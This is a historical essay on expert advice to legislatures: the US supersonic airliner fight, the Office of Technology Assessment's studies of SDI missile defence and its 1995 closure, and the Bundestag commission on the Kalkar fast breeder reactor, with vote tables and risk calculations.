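Nixon kept both reviews confidential and approved the project on 23 September. Like Kennedy, he said he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. Bugos thinks Concorde influenced him heavily, since its prototype was about to fly faster than sound and did so the next month. Nixon made one concession to critics when his transportation secretary announced that the SST would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. This answered much of the objection to the sonic boom, but it also ruled out the supersonic overland routes that many of the FAA's forecasts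 depended on.

Lee DuBridge, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was Nixon's science adviser and had served on the first review. In March 1969 he wrote that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". A year later Senator William Proxmire, the project's leading opponent in Congress, asked the reviewers whether they had changed their minds, and only DuBridge had. He told a congressman, "I am a soldier", and deferred to the president's broader view of the matter.

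### The decision moves to Congress

Representative Henry Reuss forced the release of the first review's papers in 1969, but this initially made no difference. That December the Senate voted 58 to 22 against Proxmire's attempt to cut the project's funds. The project's chief supporters in the Senate, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, represented Washington State, where Boeing was based. They also led committees that controlled billions of dollars, so they could reward or punish colleagues.

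Citizens' groups had been trying to turn public opinion against the SST since March 1967, when the physicist William Shurcliff and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran the league in his evenings and weekends. He sent newspapers maps of the "bang zones" under likely routes and wrote a handbook that sold more than 100,000 copies. In 1970 Laurence Moss, an engineer who had become disillusioned with the SST while working at the Department of Transportation, helped unite the opposition groups in a coalition. When the department sent members of Congress maps of the contracts their states would gain, the coalition replied with a map by the economist George Eads showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received.

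The opponents also gained witnesses from inside the government. In May 1970 Russell Train, who had served on the first review and now chaired Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, testified before Proxmire's committee. He warned that 500 supersonic airliners could, over some years, raise the water content of part of the stratosphere by 50 to 100 per cent. He said the extra water might warm the surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Garwin testified too, after DuBridge had mentioned Garwin's panel in public. The White House still refused to release the panel's report, which stayed secret until the fight was over, but it could not keep Garwin from giving his own opinion.

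The House narrowly approved the funds in May 1970, but the Senate voted them down that December. The vote counts below come mainly from Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. The count for 12 May 1971 is less certain because it comes from *SST II*, a scorecard by the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group.

| Date | Chamber and question | For the SST | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
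| 17 December 1969 | Senate: remove the funds | 58 | 22 | Voteview |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate: remove $289.9 million | 41 | 52 | Voteview |
| 8 December 1970 | House: block a motion to accept the Senate's cut | 213 | 174 | Voteview |
| 18 March 1971 | House: remove further funds | 204 | 217 | Voteview |
| 18 March 1971 | House: confirm the same amendment | 204 | 215 | Voteview |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate: restore the funds | 46 | 51 | Voteview |
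| 12 May 1971 | House: use the closing-down money to continue | 201 | 195 | League of Conservation Voters |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate: remove the revived funds | 37 | 58 | Voteview |

Between the votes of December 1970 and March 1971, the House and Senate negotiated a compromise that funded the project until the end of March and promised a separate vote on its future. U.S. Senate records show that senators twice refused to end debate on the negotiated bill, by 48 to 43 and 44 to 42. In July 1971 the House voted 307 to 99 to accept the Senate's terms for closing the programme down, according to Voteview. By then, stopping the project meant layoffs, which HistoryLink puts at 7,500, during a recession in the aircraft industry.

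### Why the votes changed

Opposition in the Senate rose from 22 votes to 52 within a single Congress, so the change came almost entirely from sitting senators. The 1970 election made little difference afterwards. Seven of the eleven new senators who voted in March opposed the SST, the same margin as among their predecessors, according to Time's *How the SST Died*.

Suisman argues in *The Great Boomdoggle* that the sonic boom was the key to the opposition's victory. The boom was certainly what brought people into the campaign and what its maps showed. But officials had promised to keep supersonic flights off American land more than a year before the Senate turned against the project, so by then the boom was hurting the project at least partly by weakening its finances. *The Supersonic Transport* concludes that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money.

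For *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, John Marion Bell (1974) sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, particularly those who had switched sides. From their replies and contemporary reports, he concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental case was strong enough alone to stop the project. Politicians may explain an old vote with reasons that flatter them, but the timing supports Bell, because the project had easily survived both the market study, which predated Kennedy's proposal, and the 1965 boom survey.

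By 1970 money was tighter and the environment had become a national issue in an election year. The fear that the aircraft would harm the atmosphere was new to most of the public, and it was the least settled of the objections. Train had stressed water vapour, but in 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston identified nitrogen oxides in the exhaust as a threat to ozone, and later work suggested that they might matter more than water vapour. That March, Kurlander writes, the atmospheric physicist James McDonald told a House hearing that ozone loss could cause 10,000 more cases of skin cancer. Congress could not have known whether this figure was right, and Train had asked only that countries understand the effects before they flew large fleets.

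Distrust is harder to separate from the other motives. Officials had hidden unfavourable reviews and told Congress that there was no evidence of likely harm, which gave wavering members a reason to discount their assurances. Publicity also weakened the project's protectors. An aide to Magnuson said afterwards that trading votes and pressuring colleagues worked only while an issue attracted little national attention. The 1969 reviews failed to persuade the president who ordered them, but two reviewers, Train and Garwin, became the opposition's most damaging witnesses.

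### What became of Concorde

Supporters had warned for a decade that the United States would fall behind. *The Supersonic Transport* (Chatham and Huddle, 1971), a Library of Congress study, noted that the world might get a supersonic airliner anyway and that the real question might be "whose SST".

Concorde entered service in the mid-1970s. Its makers built twenty. Fourteen went to Air France and British Airways at prices far below the official one, and the other six never carried passengers. The Soviet Union built seventeen Tu-144s, its own supersonic airliner. Both aircraft needed massive government subsidies, according to Invention and Technology's *The Other SSTs*. Neither took over the world market as Halaby had feared.

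Concorde's failure does not prove that the American aircraft would have failed too. Its designers planned for 298 passengers, compared with Concorde's 112, and airlines had ordered 122 of the planes. But it would have burned about twice as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747, by Moss's figures, and could not have flown supersonically over the United States.

In 1949 Americans knew almost nothing about Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb, but Concorde's weaknesses were much easier to see, and Nixon's own reviewers described them in 1969. Coming second was also less dangerous in a commercial race. Black and Osborne advised in 1963 that a better American aircraft could win most of the world market even if it arrived two or three years after Concorde.

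## The US Office of Technology Assessment and missile defence, 1972 to 1995

During the fight over the supersonic airliner, members of Congress got much of their expert advice from officials who wanted to build it, and the White House withheld unfavourable reviews from Congress. Some members had complained about this dependence for years. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett said that committees far too often relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program", who would spend any money Congress approved. In 1972 Congress founded its own agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, to provide early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms. The office produced about 750 studies, papers and other documents before Congress closed it in 1995.

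The office's founders designed it to serve both parties. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history the Congressional Research Service wrote for Congress, describes the arrangements in the 1972 law. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the office's policies. The chair alternated between the two chambers, and the office's director sat on the board without a vote. The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also request one, as could the director after consulting the board. The law entitled the office to information from government departments but barred it from running laboratories or test facilities, so its analysts had to rely on experiments done by others.

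The office was small. Its annual budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and from 1985 Congress capped its staff at 143, though it also hired many contractors. According to Michael Warner's *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984), a critical study from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the office completed 15 to 20 full reports a year, each of which took one to two years, cost about $500,000 on average and ran to 200 or 300 pages. As many as 100 outsiders might review a draft.

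### Options instead of recommendations

The Office of Technology Assessment usually avoided advice like the General Advisory Committee's 1949 recommendation against developing the hydrogen bomb. Peter Blair, who worked at the office and later wrote a book about it, explained that its reports were meant to inform debate without recommending specific policies. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that this suited Congress. Many members, he wrote, wanted a trustworthy account of the pros and cons so that they could make up their own minds, rather than experts telling them what to do.

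The office also had a political reason for restraint. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bruce Bimber links experts' political strategies to the structure of the institutions they work in, and uses the office to test his theory. Its analysts answered to a board of twelve politicians from two parties and depended on Congress for funding every year. If they had recommended against a weapon the president favoured, they might have lost the support of half the board.

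Richard Sclove, writing for the Woodrow Wilson Center, objected that the office sometimes made policy analysis look more objective than it can be, because analysts make value judgements when they decide what to study and which effects matter. Offering options has a further drawback in a go or no-go decision, because politicians can still choose whichever option they already preferred, even if the analysts find that the project is very unlikely to achieve its purpose.

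### Assessing weapons that existed only on paper

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The following year the Defense Department set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to research ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. People nicknamed it "Star Wars" because some of the proposed weapons were lasers and particle beams based in space.

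A long-range missile burns its rocket motors for the first few minutes of flight, called the boost phase. It then releases its warheads and any decoys, sometimes ten or more objects in all, which coast through space and fall back through the atmosphere. A defender would like to strike during the boost phase, when one hit destroys every warhead on board, but this requires weapons that can reach a missile over enemy territory within minutes.

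The office commissioned Ashton Carter, a physicist who became secretary of defense three decades later, to study these weapons. Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, wrote that every scheme for a complete defence was still among "only paper concepts", so nobody could analyse them as closely as a missile already in engineering development. He based his analysis instead on general properties that were unlikely to change with the designs.

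One problem for the defender was the length of the boost phase. The American MX missile burned for three minutes and the Soviet SS-18 for five. But studies for the Defense Department had shown that engineers could build a missile about the size of the MX that burned for less than a minute, if they accepted a 25 per cent smaller payload. It would burn out at an altitude of 80 to 90 kilometres, where the atmosphere would shield it from some kinds of beam. The Soviet Union could therefore make the defender's task much harder at a moderate cost, whichever beam weapon the United States chose.

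Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote" that neither the public nor policymakers should count on it. Nobody had yet built any of the proposed beam weapons to the required standard, even in a laboratory. He thought combining them into a reliable system that could survive Soviet countermeasures would be a separate and harder problem. He was less definite about partial defences, which might protect American missile silos or disrupt a small attack. Their value depended on what the administration wanted them to do, which he found unclear.

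### The Pentagon and the Heritage Foundation

The Defense Department asked the office to withdraw Carter's paper, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". The office's director, John Gibbons, asked three outside experts to review the paper and the department's criticisms, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Warner complained that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence, but he gave evidence of this for only one, the physicist Charles Townes. Carter had thanked a second reviewer, the retired general Glenn Kent, for his help with the paper, which is another reason to doubt the reviewers' independence.

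Warner's complaints about procedure were stronger. The board had to approve full reports, but the director could publish a "background paper" without board approval if it cost no more than $30,000. Carter's study was a background paper that cost $29,700. The office sent it to board members on 23 April 1984, and Senator Larry Pressler released it the next day. Gibbons then read long passages from it to a Senate committee, and several commentators took one contractor's judgement for the office's official view.

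Critics also accused Carter of revealing secrets. He and the office's programme manager had shown a draft to an Army official, who warned them that it contained sensitive material, but they published it without formal clearance. Carter maintained that the important physics was well known. The Defense Department was reportedly reluctant to request an FBI investigation because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages in public. Senator Orrin Hatch, a member of the board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to look into the matter.

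Warner proposed that the board approve every publication, that advisory panels be able to veto reports they considered biased, and that the office print the comments of any government agency whose information it used. He did not want to abolish the office, and he judged its quality controls about as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies, but he reminded the office that Congress could close it. Senator Ted Stevens had given a similar warning in March 1984, before Carter's paper appeared. He worried that by taking on such partisan questions Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

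### The full assessment of 1985

Two congressional committees requested a full study, which the office published in September 1985 as *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies*. The office wanted to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate, but it reached eight findings, some of them blunt. One was that it appeared impossible to ensure the survival of the American population if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. The office thought the administration now shared this view, because the administration planned to combine defences with negotiated cuts in missiles.

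Smaller aims were more promising, according to the paper. The technology was "reasonably well in hand" to make a Soviet attack on missile silos and other hardened targets considerably more expensive. No known physical law ruled out a layered defence, but many components had to improve at least tenfold. Nobody could yet say how effective an affordable system would be.

The analysts had undertaken not to choose between policies, but they found it hard to describe the risks without favouring some policies over others. Their last finding came close to a recommendation. They thought it would be "prudent" for the United States to conduct whatever research it chose in a way that gave the Soviet Union little reason to deploy its own defences first, which might mean limiting and slowing American research.

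### Software that would face its first real test in a war

Congress then passed a law asking for a second full study of whether missile defences were feasible, whether they could survive being attacked, and whether anyone could write the software. By this time, officials were planning to build the system in phases. The first phase would use rockets in orbit to hit Soviet missiles as they rose and rockets launched from the ground to hit warheads in space. Officials expected this phase to make Soviet planners uncertain about the outcome of an attack, and said they had never aimed for a leakproof shield.

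The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) explains how even a leaky defence might help. Suppose 2,000 warheads are heading for 1,000 targets, one warhead at each of 500 targets and three at each of the rest. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through, and the expected number of surviving targets is:

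500 × 1/2 + 500 × (1/2)³ ≈ 312

If the defender can see where each warhead is going, it can first protect the targets that need the fewest interceptors. It uses 500 interceptors to save the targets facing one warhead each, and the other 500 to save 166 of those facing three. This saves 666 targets, more than twice as many. The tactic requires sensors that can tell warheads from decoys, and nobody had yet shown that such sensors were possible.

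The office thought that, on very optimistic assumptions, the United States might deploy such a first phase between 1995 and 2000. The system might destroy anywhere from a few to "a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads and protect a useful share of certain military targets. But the Soviet Union could threaten the parts in orbit with nuclear anti-satellite weapons.

The finding that attracted most attention concerned software. Large programs, such as those that ran the long-distance telephone network, had become dependable only after engineers had used and corrected them for a long time. Missile defence software would have to work correctly in the first large nuclear attack without such a period of use, while controlling new technology and meeting changing requirements. The office judged that there was a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system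 would fail catastrophically in that first attack. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance, an admittedly arbitrary threshold. The system might not even pass the more realistic peacetime tests, and the office thought software engineering was unlikely to improve enough to change this.

SDI officials replied that they could manage the software and test it adequately. They pointed out that the United States had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defences without complete system tests. The comparison is partly fair, because the office had acknowledged in 1985 that nobody had fully tested nuclear missile forces in operation. But a missile force can still deter an enemy if many of its missiles fail, while a shield that loses 90 per cent of its performance lets most of an attack through.

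The office gave no figure for the probability of failure, and could hardly have calculated one. It argued from experience with other large programs and from the nature of the task, so its argument was useful even before the government had chosen a particular laser or rocket. Uncertainty about whether the weapon would work had been a milder problem for the hydrogen bomb, because its designers could test a bomb by exploding it, whereas even a finished missile defence could not be tested against a real Soviet attack in peacetime.

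The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically, which was a stronger claim than the office had made. Most newspaper readers would never see the office's definition of "significant", so its careful wording gave it limited protection against being taken for an opponent of the programme.

The public also received an incomplete report. The office had delivered a classified version in August 1987, and the Defense Department took until the following spring to agree on what the office could publish. SDI officials helped the office revise the whole text and accepted the result as unclassified, but the department withheld the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the defences. The office protested that publishing them would tell the Soviet Union nothing new and that withholding them stifled debate in the United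 States. It printed the main conclusions of those chapters without the supporting analysis.

### What the reports changed

About a year later, the journalist Scott Shuger suggested in *How to Revolutionize Washington with 140 People* that the office might already have stopped SDI. The order of events makes this doubtful.

| Date | Missile defence programme | Office's work |
|---|---|---|
| March 1983 | Reagan sets the goal of eliminating the threat from nuclear missiles | None yet on SDI |
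| April 1984 | The Defense Department charters the SDI organisation | Carter's background paper |
| 1985 | Officials plan to spend about $33 billion in six years, then decide on development in the early 1990s | First full report |
| Autumn 1986 | Officials begin to study a limited first phase | Second study under way |
| Mid-1987 | They propose experiments that need much larger budgets than Congress has provided | Classified report delivered in August |
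| Spring 1988 | Planning for the first phase continues | Public report with the software finding |
| 1991 | President George H. W. Bush redirects the programme towards limited attacks | No further full report on SDI |
| 1993 | The Clinton administration renames the organisation and gives priority to defence against shorter-range missiles | None |

Congress had limited the programme's funding before it saw the software finding. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that SDI had so far been able to spend only a fraction of what the government's experts thought necessary to find out whether missile defence was feasible. Carter's paper and the 1985 report may have encouraged Congress to limit the funding, but Congress was also trying to reduce the deficit, and automatic cuts in 1986 took $0.7 million from the office's own small budget.

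The retreat from a perfect shield had other causes too. One of the panels the Defense Department appointed after Reagan's speech wrote that it was impossible to say "when or whether" the country could reach the ultimate goal, and examined what partial defences could do. Outside the government, the American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* evaluated lasers and particle beams because scientists disagreed sharply about them. Members of Congress who doubted the programme could therefore cite several expert sources.

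The end of the Cold War then changed what missile defence had to do. The office's most pessimistic findings assumed a massive attack by a Soviet Union determined to overcome the defences. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and a system designed to stop a few missiles would have far fewer objects to track. This gave two presidents a strong reason to change the programme's aims, regardless of the office's findings.

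The office's main effect was probably on the debate over missile defence. It gave Congress a public account of the programme that did not come from the people running it, and it made officials answer specific objections about software and survivability, but research continued after each report.

Shuger's other examples are better evidence of the office's influence. The office found that a 10 per cent tax credit had almost no effect on companies' energy savings, and Congress dropped the credit after learning this. Members of Congress often cited the office's study of lie detectors in the hearings that led to a ban on their use by most private employers. In both cases the office was judging something that already existed, so it could study actual results.

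### The closure in 1995

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and promised a smaller government. In 1995 Congress stopped funding the office, apart from $3.6 million to close it down. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the House spending bill, said the office had done "a good job" but duplicated the work of other agencies. Senator Daniel Inouye disagreed, arguing that the General Accounting Office employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' requests.

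Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have cut 50 of the office's 190 jobs and moved most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service. A Senate committee wrote at the time that the House had adopted the plan, but the Congressional Research Service later reported that it had not passed. The Senate committee opposed the merger, and the final law did not place the office in the Research Service or anywhere else.

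Critics had also long complained that the office was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after decisions had been made. Some of the delay came from consultation meant to make the reports fair. Fred Wood, a former staff member, called public participation a "bedrock" principle of the office but admitted that it took time and could still leave people dissatisfied. Another former staff member called the charge that the office had excluded citizens "outrageous".

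The office's slowness did little harm in the case of missile defence. Reagan announced the programme before the office had studied it, but nobody expected to decide on full development until the early 1990s, so even the 1988 report arrived in time. An office that needs up to two years for each report would struggle to report in time on a technology that developers can build in a few months.

It is hard to know how much SDI contributed to the closure. Packard's case rested on duplication and cost, and the software report was seven years old. But some Republicans had distrusted the office throughout the 1980s. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on SDI "pernicious and distorted", and according to a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, Republicans opposed reviving the office mainly because they believed it was biased. Its practice of offering options had not persuaded its critics that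 it was neutral. The savings were also tiny by federal standards. Most likely, the election gave budget cutters their opportunity, and earlier disputes had left the office with too few Republican defenders to survive.

### What Congress has used since

Congress at first turned more often to the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, but soon used them no more than before. It then gave some of the work to the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. A trial in 2002 produced a study of fingerprint and other biometric technologies for border control. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 technology assessments, about as many as the old office had completed in a single year. In 2019 GAO created a science and technology team of 49 people, which has since grown to more than 100. The team also audits federal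 science programmes and gives Congress technical help.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so in 2020 it could still have revived the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House had voted to give the office $6 million, but the final spending law provided nothing. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service. It did not evaluate whether to revive the office, because its panel believed that Congress had already chosen GAO for the task.

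The campaign to revive the Office of Technology Assessment continued in 2026. U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create* (2026) announced a bill for a Congressional Office of Technology on 29 October. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the bill is meant to help lawmakers deal with artificial intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists supports the plan. According to *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*, by the think tank R Street, conservatives in particular still have doubts about the old office's methods and its "political baggage".

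## The German parliament and the Kalkar breeder reactor, 1978 to 1991

Decisions on missile defence could be made without waiting for the Office of Technology Assessment's reports. The Bundestag, West Germany's federal parliament, gave assessment a firmer role in its decisions on an experimental nuclear reactor at Kalkar, on the lower Rhine. On 14 December 1978 it resolved that construction should continue, but that it expected to hold a fundamental debate and decide again before the reactor started operating. A commission of members of parliament and outside experts would prepare that decision.

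Construction had begun in 1973, so parliament was adding a decision point partway through. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1982), the commission's later report on the reactor, some members feared that this one plant would irrevocably commit the country to its technology. The reactor needed parliament's political approval as well as the ordinary safety licence, which the state of North Rhine-Westphalia was granting in stages.

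### What a fast breeder is

Most reactors get their energy mainly by splitting uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. A fast breeder can use much of the rest. Fast neutrons from its plutonium-rich core strike uranium-238 and turn some of it into plutonium, so the reactor can produce more fuel than it consumes. Keck (1985), in *Politische Steuerung von Großtechnologie*, recalls that people once praised the breeder as a practically inexhaustible source of energy.

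Water slows neutrons down, so the Kalkar reactor, SNR 300, used liquid sodium as its coolant. Sodium works at low pressure, and under certain conditions it can carry heat away from a shut-down reactor without pumps. But it burns easily in moist air and reacts violently with water.

The main fear was that the core would lose its coolant. In an ordinary water-cooled reactor this stops the chain reaction, although the remaining heat can melt the fuel. In SNR 300, boiling of the sodium coolant or fuel slumping together could speed the reaction up until a burst of power destroyed the core. Engineers called this a Bethe-Tait accident, after the two physicists who worked out its theory. The reactor's engineers designed its vessel to withstand 370 megajoules of mechanical energy, about as much as 90 kilograms of TNT releases.

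Plutonium was itself dangerous because it is highly toxic and can be made into bombs. Critics on the commission warned that the fresh fuel could be used directly in weapons, and that after some years the uranium around the core would contain enough high-quality plutonium for several dozen bombs.

### A commission built around disagreement

The Bundestag set up its commission unanimously in March 1979, with seven members of parliament and eight outside experts. The parties deliberately nominated experts who disagreed, including Wolf Häfele, who had led the German breeder project from its start in 1960, and Günter Altner of the Institute for Applied Ecology in Freiburg. In his opening statement, the chairman, Reinhard Ueberhorst, asked supporters of nuclear power to help plan an energy supply that could do without it, and opponents to define technical conditions under which they would find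 it acceptable. The statement is printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik“* (1980).

The members set out several energy futures for the next fifty years, some with much more nuclear power and some with none. They judged these by four criteria: economic viability, and compatibility with the environment, with society, and with international relations, which included the spread of nuclear weapons. Because both sides had agreed on the futures and the criteria, they could discuss whether the country would need breeders at all, as well as whether one particular breeder was safe.

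In June 1980 a majority of the commission recommended waiting until about 1990 to choose between breeders, ordinary reactors only, and no nuclear power. The government could make that choice then if it had made a serious effort to save energy and develop renewable sources. Until then, the majority wanted engineers to continue developing the breeder so that it remained an option. This was an argument from option value, like Henry Smyth's against the hydrogen bomb, but it favoured building, partly because the commission wanted to keep the teams of scientists and engineers together.

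The commission did not decide whether the reactor should operate. Some members already expected to approve operation, others were not yet sure enough, and the construction schedule did not require a decision. It asked for a review of the scientific literature on how violent a Bethe-Tait accident could be, and for a study comparing the reactor's risk with that of a modern water-cooled reactor.

The first commission also proposed two tests. The first compared the breeder with a modern water-cooled reactor. The majority wanted the breeder to be at least as safe, and a minority wanted its safety to be comparable. The second test, which the commission agreed on unanimously, applied to any energy system. It required both the risk, meaning the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage, and the greatest damage an accident could do to be acceptable. In 1982, the two sides of a second commission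 with largely the same members relied on different tests.

### Two studies that never became one

The research ministry gave the risk study to the Gesellschaft für Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), the country's established reactor safety institute, led by Adolf Birkhofer. At Ueberhorst's suggestion, the ministry also brought in the physicist Jochen Benecke, who founded a research group of critics for the study. The critics were formally subcontractors of GRS but were responsible for their own findings. Birkhofer was to combine both groups' work in one report. The two sides were to record their points of agreement together and leave only the remaining disputes to the politicians.

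The arrangement was flawed because Birkhofer also sat on the commission and would vote based on his own institute's study. Time also ran out before anyone wrote the joint report. GRS delivered its report in April 1982, but the critics fell behind and the Bundestag had to extend the deadline. The critics' second volume arrived on 13 September, eleven days before the commission finished its work.

The table compares the worst accidents that the two groups calculated with the worst in an earlier German study of water-cooled reactors. Where a cell gives two figures, the result depends on the type of plutonium in the fuel.

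| Worst calculated accident | Existing water-cooled reactor | SNR 300, according to GRS | SNR 300, according to the critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plutonium and similar elements released | 0.3% | 5% | 38% |
| Early deaths from radiation | 14,500 | None | Up to 800 or 1,400 |
| Later deaths from cancer | 100,000 | 14,000 or 35,000 | 1 million or 2.7 million |

Both groups accepted that an accident could release more than the 370 megajoules. GRS put the chance at about one in 100 million per year. The critics thought that a melting core could surge repeatedly and release far more energy, and they assumed that half of the core might escape as vapour into the containment building. They gave no probability for the deaths they calculated.

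Members of the majority wrote that the critics had reached these numbers by confusing the diameter of plutonium particles with their radius, assuming that the gut absorbs ten times the accepted amount of plutonium, and multiplying the biological effect of its radiation by five. With accepted values, they reported, the critics' own method gave about the same damage as the GRS result. GRS and the Karlsruhe research centre, where the breeder project had started, did that check, so it was hardly independent. But confusing a diameter with a radius is an error regardless of who reports it, and the figure of 2.7 million deaths is hard to defend.

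The GRS study was weak in a different place. SNR 300 had two separate systems for shutting down the reactor in an emergency, and a severe accident was most likely to begin with both failing. GRS gave each system a failure probability of one in 10,000 per year. If the failures were completely independent, the chance of both would be:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

If one cause always disabled both systems, the chance would stay at 10⁻⁴. The systems shared a reactor vessel and a coolant, so the true chance lay somewhere between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸, which is 10,000 times smaller. GRS chose the geometric middle, 10⁻⁶. The plant's critics on the commission conceded that this might be sound engineering instinct, but nobody could check it. GRS based its estimate of the chance of exceeding 370 megajoules partly on a survey of about a dozen specialists, all of whom had helped to develop breeders.

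The exercise did improve knowledge of the reactor. GRS discovered that the outer containment would leak badly above an excess pressure of 0.6 bar, and that engineers could raise this limit to 0.9 bar by redesigning the weak points. It then calculated casualties for the strengthened version. The opponents noted that the reactor being licensed lacked these changes. Without the changes, they wrote, the containment would fail within seconds in the worst accident, and the damage would be several times greater.

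### Probability or the worst case

In September 1982, eleven of the second commission's sixteen members recommended that the Bundestag lift its reservation. They found that the risk of SNR 300 was in the same range as that of existing reactors. The other five, including the new chairman, Harald Schäfer, disagreed because they considered the probability of an accident "essentially unknown" and the worst case considerably larger than in a water-cooled reactor.

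The two sides disagreed about which quantity should decide the matter. Nine of the majority's members argued that nobody can prove an absolute upper limit to the damage from any technology. Because people can always imagine a worse accident, they reasoned, the size of an accident means little without its probability. They also pointed out that courts and lawmakers had already accepted the risk of ordinary reactors, which could therefore serve as a standard for comparison.

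The minority replied that multiplying probability by damage treats one accident with a hundred deaths as equal to a hundred accidents with one death each. An insurer can use this method only while no single loss is large enough to ruin it, and the largest nuclear accidents are uninsurable. A society might likewise be unable to cope with a catastrophe, even if its average yearly toll looked small.

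A rough calculation shows how much depended on the probability. Suppose the critics were right that an accident could kill 2.7 million people. At the chance GRS gave for exceeding the design limit, the average would be:

10⁻⁸ × 2,700,000 = 0.027 deaths per year

If the chance were instead 10⁻⁴, the top of the range for both shutdown systems failing, and every such failure led to that accident, the average would be 270 deaths per year. People who trusted the GRS probability would still get a low average even if they doubted its casualty figures, but those who rejected the probability had no usable average and could compare only the worst cases.

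The minority had good reasons to distrust the studies. The plant was unfinished and had no operating manual, and some of the data came from Phénix, a French breeder. The studies also left out sabotage, war and unplanned interventions by staff, which might be more likely than the technical failures they counted. The minority added that the chance of having overlooked a type of accident is different from the chance that such an accident will happen. An analyst may be almost certain that a list of accidents is complete, but any accident it omits could still be quite likely.

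Häfele wrote in 1972 that engineers could not make large-scale nuclear power safe by trial and error, because the errors would be too big. The minority used this argument against the reactor he supported.

The minority had a weaker case about the worst possible accident. By the GRS figures, the worst accident in an existing reactor would kill more people than the worst at Kalkar, partly because the existing reactor was more than four times as powerful. To reach the opposite conclusion, the minority had to accept at least some of the critics' figures or correct those of GRS. The flaw in the containment was a strong reason for a correction. The minority also noted that saboteurs might release more plutonium than the 5 per cent GRS allowed for, and that GRS had ignored accidents it thought less likely than one in a billion per year. These points show that the GRS worst case was too low for the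 reactor as designed, but they do not provide a replacement figure.

Two members of the majority, the Social Democratic member of parliament Peter Reuschenbach and the trade union leader Alois Pfeiffer, took a middle position. They agreed that the breeder's core could do more damage if an attack broke through its barriers. They still voted for operating the reactor, on condition that its operators took more than the usual care, and stressed that they were approving one research reactor rather than a series of breeders.

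The minority also insisted on weighing the Kalkar reactor's risks against its benefits. The first commission had accepted the risks of existing reactors because of their benefits, and the minority asked what benefit would justify this reactor. They thought energy policy had changed so much in twenty years that the country no longer needed it. The majority left the future of breeders for the commission's final report and treated costs as outside its mandate.

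### A finished plant without a licence

The Bundestag lifted its reservation on 3 December 1982, two months after a change of government. An early election then cut the commission's work short. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung und Technologie* (1985) lists the work the commission left unfinished, including its assessment of breeders as a type of reactor. By 1985 the governing parties saw no need for political action on that question until SNR 300 was running. Parliament had cleared the plant and postponed the question of breeder technology, even though the 1978 resolution arose from the fear that one plant would commit the country to that technology.

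The reservation had caused no delay, because the builders did not finish the plant until 1985. By then the Social Democrats, who governed North Rhine-Westphalia, were turning against nuclear power, and the state did not grant the operating licence. The federal government tried to overrule the state with a formal instruction, which the Federal Constitutional Court upheld in May 1990. The plant still did not get its licence, and its backers abandoned the project in March 1991. In the history *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, Marth (1992), a member of the project, blames its failure entirely on politics and calls the result an investment ruin.

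The commission had recommended that the reactor operate, but it never did, so the advice did not determine the outcome. The minority's report may have given Social Democrats arguments for refusing, since both politicians who signed it belonged to their party. But the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is a more likely reason their opposition hardened, and it would have had much the same effect without the report.

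### Money already spent

According to Marth, the project's planners at Karlsruhe estimated in 1960 that it would cost 200 million marks. The scientific panel that approved it explicitly allowed for stopping after three years. Keck estimated that by 1985 West Germany had spent about ten billion marks developing breeders, roughly 50 times the 1960 estimate, though the two sums do not cover the same work. The 1985 federal budget set aside another 434 million marks for breeder development.

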